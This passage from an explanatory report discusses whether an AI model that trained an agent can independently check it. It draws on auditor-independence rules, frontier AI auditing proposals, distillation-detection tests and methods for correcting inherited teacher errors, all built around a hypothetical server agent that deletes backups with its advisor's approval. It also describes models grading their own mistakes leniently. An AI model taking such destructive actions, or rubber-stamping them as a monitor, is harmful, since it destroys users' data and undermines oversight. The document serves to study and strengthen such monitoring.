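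Independence rules also reduce the choice of auditors. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described a company whose audit committee felt that the restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. Large multinational companies can use only the biggest firms, and a firm that already provides a banned service would have to stop providing it before taking on the audit. Ho also reports that SEC staff are reviewing the rules, partly because of AI and partly because private equity firms are investing in accounting firms, but that Hohl denied the aim was to weaken them.

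A developer looking for an outside advisor may have a similar problem, because only a few companies make the most capable models, and those models make many of the same mistakes. Some regulators are considering changing their rules, and IESBA (2026) has asked researchers to help it work out what counts as genuine independence.

### How an AI advisor differs from an auditor

Auditors have reasons to approve bad work that a model doesn't have. They want to keep the client's fees, and objecting to their own valuation would mean admitting a mistake to the client who paid for it. The SEC tries to limit the financial pressure by banning audit fees that depend on results and pay that rewards audit partners for selling the client other services. The large model earns nothing from either of its jobs. Its developer may earn more when a customer uses it for both, but this doesn't give the model a stake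 in any particular deletion.

A model also has no reputation to protect, and a fresh copy has no record of writing the worked examples. This should remove self-review problems caused by embarrassment, but it doesn't remove all favouritism, since models grade their own mistakes and their students' answers leniently even in fresh conversations.

An AI advisor also has two practical advantages over an auditor. It can read every irreversible command before the agent runs it, whereas an audit usually covers a sample of transactions after the year has ended. A developer can also test the advisor as often as it likes on hundreds of commands with known answers, and an audit partner would not agree to that kind of testing.

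Other differences make the AI case worse. Fees and reputation can tempt an auditor to approve bad accounts, but the auditor can lose both if investors find out. In the decade before the 2022 staff statement, the SEC brought four cases that rested mainly on its general standard of independence, all involving Ernst & Young. A model has no licence or clients to lose. If it wrongly approves a deletion, it will probably make the same mistake again unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

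An accounting firm can also assign a different person to review the work. Suppose one accountant makes 100 mistakes in a set of valuations, and a colleague with different training and experience would repeat only 30 of them. If the colleague redoes the valuations and objects to every difference, 30 mistakes remain. A second copy of a model that solves each case in the same way would leave all 100 if it redid the work, though it might catch some if asked to look for errors instead.

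The SEC's rotation rule depends on the same difference between people. A lead audit partner may serve a client for at most five years in a row and must then stay away for five. The new partner may question things the old one had stopped noticing. A new conversation with the large model doesn't have this effect when the mistake is in its weights.

Knowing the client may also help an auditor more than it helps an AI advisor. Accountants who prepare a company's tax returns remember what they learned about the company, which may explain the tax result. The large model's weights don't change when it writes several thousand worked examples, so it retains nothing about the company's servers, though the company could give it notes. Having the model check the agent it trained therefore has the main disadvantage of self-review without this benefit.

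The final difference is that a company's managers know their own business and may dispute an accountant's valuation of the patent before it reaches the accounts. The server agent is unlikely to raise such an objection, because it learned about unattached volumes from the large model. The agent and the large model may therefore share a single set of beliefs about the volume.

The lack of clear harm in human audits shouldn't reassure the server company much, because the firms in that research could use different people for the two jobs and their clients could argue with them. The restatement study doesn't show that a teacher makes a bad advisor either; only tests of the models themselves could show that.

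### Independence in audits of AI developers

Some people want to hold AI developers to the same standard as auditors. *AI cannot audit itself and the profession knows why*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, objects that the same institution now develops, evaluates and certifies an AI system, and concludes that the resulting certification is only an assertion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) makes a detailed proposal for outside experts to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and to examine the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would interview staff and get confidential information about the models' internals and how the company trains them, uses its computing power and makes decisions.

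The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

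Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would work under standard terms, so that a developer couldn't shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. An official body modelled on the PCAOB would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

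These safeguards, which Brundage and colleagues set out in their executive summary, deal with money, careers and outside influence. None of them covers which models trained an auditor's AI tools or supplied their weights. This lineage could matter a great deal, because Brundage and colleagues propose automating audit procedures wherever feasible and suggest having AI summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. If the developer's own model, or one distilled from it, writes those summaries, they may leave out a fault that the auditor most needs to know about.

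The proposed access to training processes would at least let an auditor find out whether an agent's advisor had also trained it. The auditor would then have to check whether any of its own tools had trained the agent. An auditing firm could have no financial ties to the server company or to the large model's developer and still use that model to review the agent's logs. The firm would meet all the safeguards in the summary, but its software might still classify the deletion of the backups as routine cleaning.

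## How can a developer measure and restore independence?

A developer can measure how much protection a teacher gives as a checker by testing it and an unrelated checker on mistakes where the right answers are known. If the teacher does badly, the developer can change how the agent learns or is checked. Either way, the developer needs correct answers or evidence that didn't come from the teacher.

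### A measurement in five steps

The server company could run the test like this:

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** Old repair tickets are suitable if they record what happened afterwards. Staff can also set up test servers and place backups, leftovers and customer files on them. The answers must not come from the large model or its relatives.
2. **Find the teacher's mistakes.** The large model decides each case several times, and the company notes which cases it gets wrong every time.
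3. **Find the student's mistakes.** The agent decides the same cases. The company counts how often it repeats the teacher's wrong answer and how often it slips where the teacher was right.
4. **Have the teacher check the agent's answers.** The large model judges each answer in a fresh conversation, with the evidence it would have in real use. Right and wrong answers are mixed together, and nothing indicates who wrote them.
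5. **Have an unrelated checker judge the same answers.** It should be about as accurate on these cases as the teacher.

The company then compares the two false acceptance rates, for shared mistakes and for slips. A checker could get a rate of zero by objecting to everything, so false alarms matter too. If both checkers give a probability that a command is faulty, the company can set their thresholds so that each rejects the same share of correct commands, say 5%.

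A teacher that approves more mistakes than the unrelated checker may just be lenient with every agent. To find out, the company could have both checkers judge mistakes from an agent that a different model trained, much as Jin and colleagues had six models judge one another's mistakes. The company can skip this test if it only wants to choose the better checker.

### How many cases does the test need?

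Take the invented student that was wrong on 152 of 1,000 decisions, and suppose the two checkers judge those mistakes as follows:

| | Unrelated checker approves | Unrelated checker objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher approves** | 24 | 46 |
| **Teacher objects** | 12 | 70 |

The teacher approves 70 mistakes (46%) and the unrelated checker 36 (24%). With n = 152 mistakes, b = 46 that only the teacher approves and c = 12 that only the other checker approves, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

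$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 22.4 \pm 9.2 \text{ points}$$

The teacher's false acceptance rate is therefore probably between 13 and 32 points higher. With the same proportions, 100 mistakes would give a margin of 11 points, and 40 would give 18, which is too wide to be much use. So the company needs roughly 100 of the agent's mistakes, which takes about 660 cases if the agent is wrong on 15% of them and 2,000 if it is wrong on 5%.

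The formula treats every mistake as separate evidence. If 50 of the 152 come from the habit of deleting unattached volumes, those 50 provide little more evidence than one observation, and the true margin is wider.

### Mistakes that the test misses

A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 decisions has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 cases. If a disaster never occurs in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 cases. An agent that makes 1,000 requests a month could still cause three such disasters in that time.

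The worst mistakes can also go unrecorded as mistakes because nobody recognised them. If nobody has yet tried to restore a deleted backup, an old ticket may record the deletion as a successful cleanup. Staff who also assume that unattached volumes are leftovers would mark the deletion as correct.

The company can partly make up for this by identifying what it must not lose and writing test cases in which an agent might destroy it. For example, it could set up fifty test servers with backups in unusual places and measure how often the advisor approves deleting the backups. This wouldn't measure how often the situation arises in real work, and the company can't write cases for mistakes it hasn't imagined.

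### What developers disclose about a model's ancestry

The company also has to know that its checker really is unrelated. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace the models and datasets behind four well-documented language models. The agent found 1,060 dependencies in chains of up to eight steps, including some the developers hadn't known about. In one case that resembles the server company's loop, Qwen3 32B generated training data for Olmo 3, an open model, and also judged Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning.

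In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced 15 families of open and closed models by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies. Their 13 categories include distillation and the use of one model to monitor another's output, so the server company's loop would appear on their maps as two arrows from the large model to the agent. They also found an inherited error described in Anthropic's documentation. An early version of Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false information generated by Claude 3, and then repeated it.

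Such maps depend on what developers publish, so a model from a secretive developer can appear to have no ancestors. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers are asked to name their five largest sources of synthetic data and the purpose of each. A teacher model that generated only a few thousand examples could easily fall outside the top five.

### Can tests reveal a model's teacher?

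Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a student with an earlier version of itself. For a text y that a candidate teacher wrote in answer to prompt x, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{earlier}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. Training on a teacher's answers makes that teacher's text more probable, so the candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher. The method identified the right one for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained and for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher.

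On the public models, it failed completely when it could use R1's final answers but not R1's reasoning. It was also less reliable at deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher. It was right 82.9% of the time for new students of familiar teachers and 60.5% for new teachers, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model's teacher using only the models' text. The method replaces each word with its part of speech and counts short sequences of these tags, which captures sentence structure and ignores content. It traced 12 of 12 public models back to R1, although other groups had trained these models further after the distillation. In controlled tests, it identified the teacher of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. It never named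 a wrong teacher when the right one was missing from the list of candidates.

However, its accuracy dropped sharply when the list included models closely related to the teacher. Jang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning can hide which model was the original teacher, so a negative result doesn't prove that a model is independent.

Other tests need more preparation or inside information:

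- Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train comparison models, some distilled from the suspected teacher and some not. In a small study with one teacher, they detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%.
- *TextSeal* (2026) adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the teacher's text. Students pick it up, but the teacher's owner must have added it before the distillation.
- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model descends from another's weights, using the order of the original's training data. It found very strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Outsiders seldom know that order.

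If a test links a proposed checker to the large model, the company has good reason to look for another checker. Even if no test finds a link, the company should compare the checkers' mistakes directly, because unrelated models also share many mistakes.

### Using the teacher to estimate errors

To avoid copying a teacher's systematic mistakes, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, use the teacher to estimate the student's errors. The developer has correct answers for one set of inputs, the source, and wants a student that works well on another set, the target. Each round has three steps:

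1. The student f answers the source inputs, and the developer calculates its errors, f(x<sub>i</sub>) − y<sub>i</sub>.
2. The developer refits the teacher to predict these errors from the inputs.
3. The refitted teacher ĝ estimates the student's errors on the target inputs, and the student moves to reduce them:

$$f_{\text{new}}(\tilde x_j) \approx f(\tilde x_j) - \eta\,\hat g(\tilde x_j)$$

Here η is the step size. The aim is to find the student that minimizes expected loss on the target plus a penalty for complexity.

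Suppose a teacher always reports 80% of the true value, and the right answer is 100. A student that imitates it learns 80. With the new method and a step size of 1, a student that starts at 0 has an error of −100, which the teacher estimates as −80, so the student moves to 80. Its error is then −20, which the teacher estimates as −16, so the student moves to 96. The next round takes it to 99.2. But if the teacher can't detect some kind of error, as when it can't tell backups from leftovers, its estimate of that error is always zero and the student never corrects it.

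Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that on some problems, direct imitation of a biased teacher keeps a constant error, even with unlimited source data. On the same problems, the error of their method shrinks at the best possible rate, in proportion to n<sup>−2β/(2α+1)</sup>, where n is the number of source examples and α and β describe the source and target data. The proof covers kernel ridge regression, a standard way of fitting smooth curves, and assumes that the same input has the same expected answer in the source and target data.

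They also tested small classifiers on photographs in ten categories, with distorted copies as the target. Direct imitation did slightly better when the distortion was light, but the new method did better when it was heavy. They didn't test language models, and refitting a large one every round would take a lot of compute.

### Correcting the teacher during training

Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, develop a related method for language models, called IterCaL. It needs an exact way to score any answer to the source prompts, but no scores for the target prompts. At the server company, a script could score what happens on test servers, while the target would be the real ones. The objective is to maximise

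$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(\tilde x_j,a)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde x_j)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid\tilde x_j)\big)\Big)$$

over the m target prompts. R is an answer's true score, between 0 and 1, and λ penalises the student π for moving away from a pretrained model π<sub>pre</sub>. Each round works as follows:

1. The teacher answers a source prompt. At a random point in the answer, IterCaL takes the teacher's next token and an alternative from the student.
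2. The pretrained model picks one of the two tokens and completes the answer, which then receives a score.
3. IterCaL uses the result to adjust a corrected copy of the teacher. The lower the score, the more likely it is to discard the result.
4. The student trains to match the corrected copy on the target prompts.

Hu and colleagues prove that the student approaches the best performance its design allows. After T rounds, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to (T+1)<sup>−1/4</sup>, so halving this limit takes about 16 times as many rounds. The most important assumption is that the same correction to the teacher works for both source and target. If the test servers have no backups on unattached volumes, the correction may not work on the real servers. For answers of H tokens, an imperfect correction can add up to 2λHδ to the shortfall, where δ is the correction's largest error in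 any token's log-probability.

Hu and colleagues also prove that direct imitation can leave a constant gap between the student and the best possible student. In their example, a student model gives yes-or-no verdicts on eight prompts but can't distinguish the prompts within each group of four. The teacher gives the ideal probabilities for six prompts but leans slightly towards yes on the other two, one of which should be no. The best student would answer yes 62% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. Direct imitation produces 58% and 57%, however long the training lasts. The difference in accuracy is small, at 53.1% for the best student and 51.9% for direct imitation. They have not yet tried IterCaL on real language models.

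### Repairing a finished student

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, developed a method for students whose original training data is no longer available. The developer supplies pairs of good and bad answers, such as "San Francisco" and "China" for where fortune cookies originated. The repair looks for new weights θ, close to the old weights θ₀, that minimise

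$$D_{\text{proxy}}(\theta,\theta_0)+\beta L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how much the student's predictions change on data that replaces the lost training data. L<sub>pref</sub> falls as the student favours the good answers more, and the last term limits the change in the weights. Shubham and colleagues approximate the solution in a single step.

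They repaired GPT-2 and Qwen students with 120 million to 1.2 billion weights. A log-odds measure of truthfulness and ethical judgement improved by 1.6% to 8.6%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%. The log-odds measure doesn't show how many answers the students would now get right.

The method targets behaviour that got worse during distillation, not mistakes copied from the teacher. Once the server company knows about the habit, it could still try the method with pairs that favour keeping unattached volumes. The agent would then be less likely to propose the deletion, though the advisor would keep the habit.

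### Changing the check

All these training methods need correct answers for at least some cases. A company with few of them may find it easier to change the check:

| Change | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor from another family | A second supplier and possibly more false alarms | The models share mistakes anyway |
| Advisor kept out of the training data | Giving up the best teacher or the best checker | Its output gets into the data indirectly |
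| Evidence the agent did not have | Engineering work and delays | The evidence is wrong or doesn't address the mistake |
| People check a sample | Staff time | Most bad commands never reach a person |

In the thousand-decision example, an equally accurate advisor from another company roughly halved the number of mistakes that got through but doubled the false alarms.

An advisor may have had a part in an agent's training even if their model families have different names. To prevent this, the company would have to exclude the advisor's answers and its work as a filter or judge from the training. This becomes harder over time. If the company trains its next agent on logs of commands the advisor approved, the advisor has helped to choose the examples, and the new agent can inherit its tendency to allow backups to be deleted.

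New evidence can help even if the advisor stays the same, as MirageCheck showed with medical images. The server company could disconnect a volume for a day before deleting it and watch for programs that fail. This tests whether the volume is a leftover without relying on either model's opinion. But the disk stays full in the meantime, and the test would probably miss a backup job that runs once a month.

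People can catch mistakes that both models share, but only slowly if they review a small random sample. Suppose 2% of approved commands are bad and staff review 5% of approvals. Even if they recognise every bad command they review, they will need about 50 reviews on average to find the first. By then the advisor will have approved about 1,000 commands, 20 of them bad. The company would do better to have a person review every proposal to delete a volume, plus a random sample of everything else. Staff can add each command they review to the collection of cases with known answers for the next test of the advisor.
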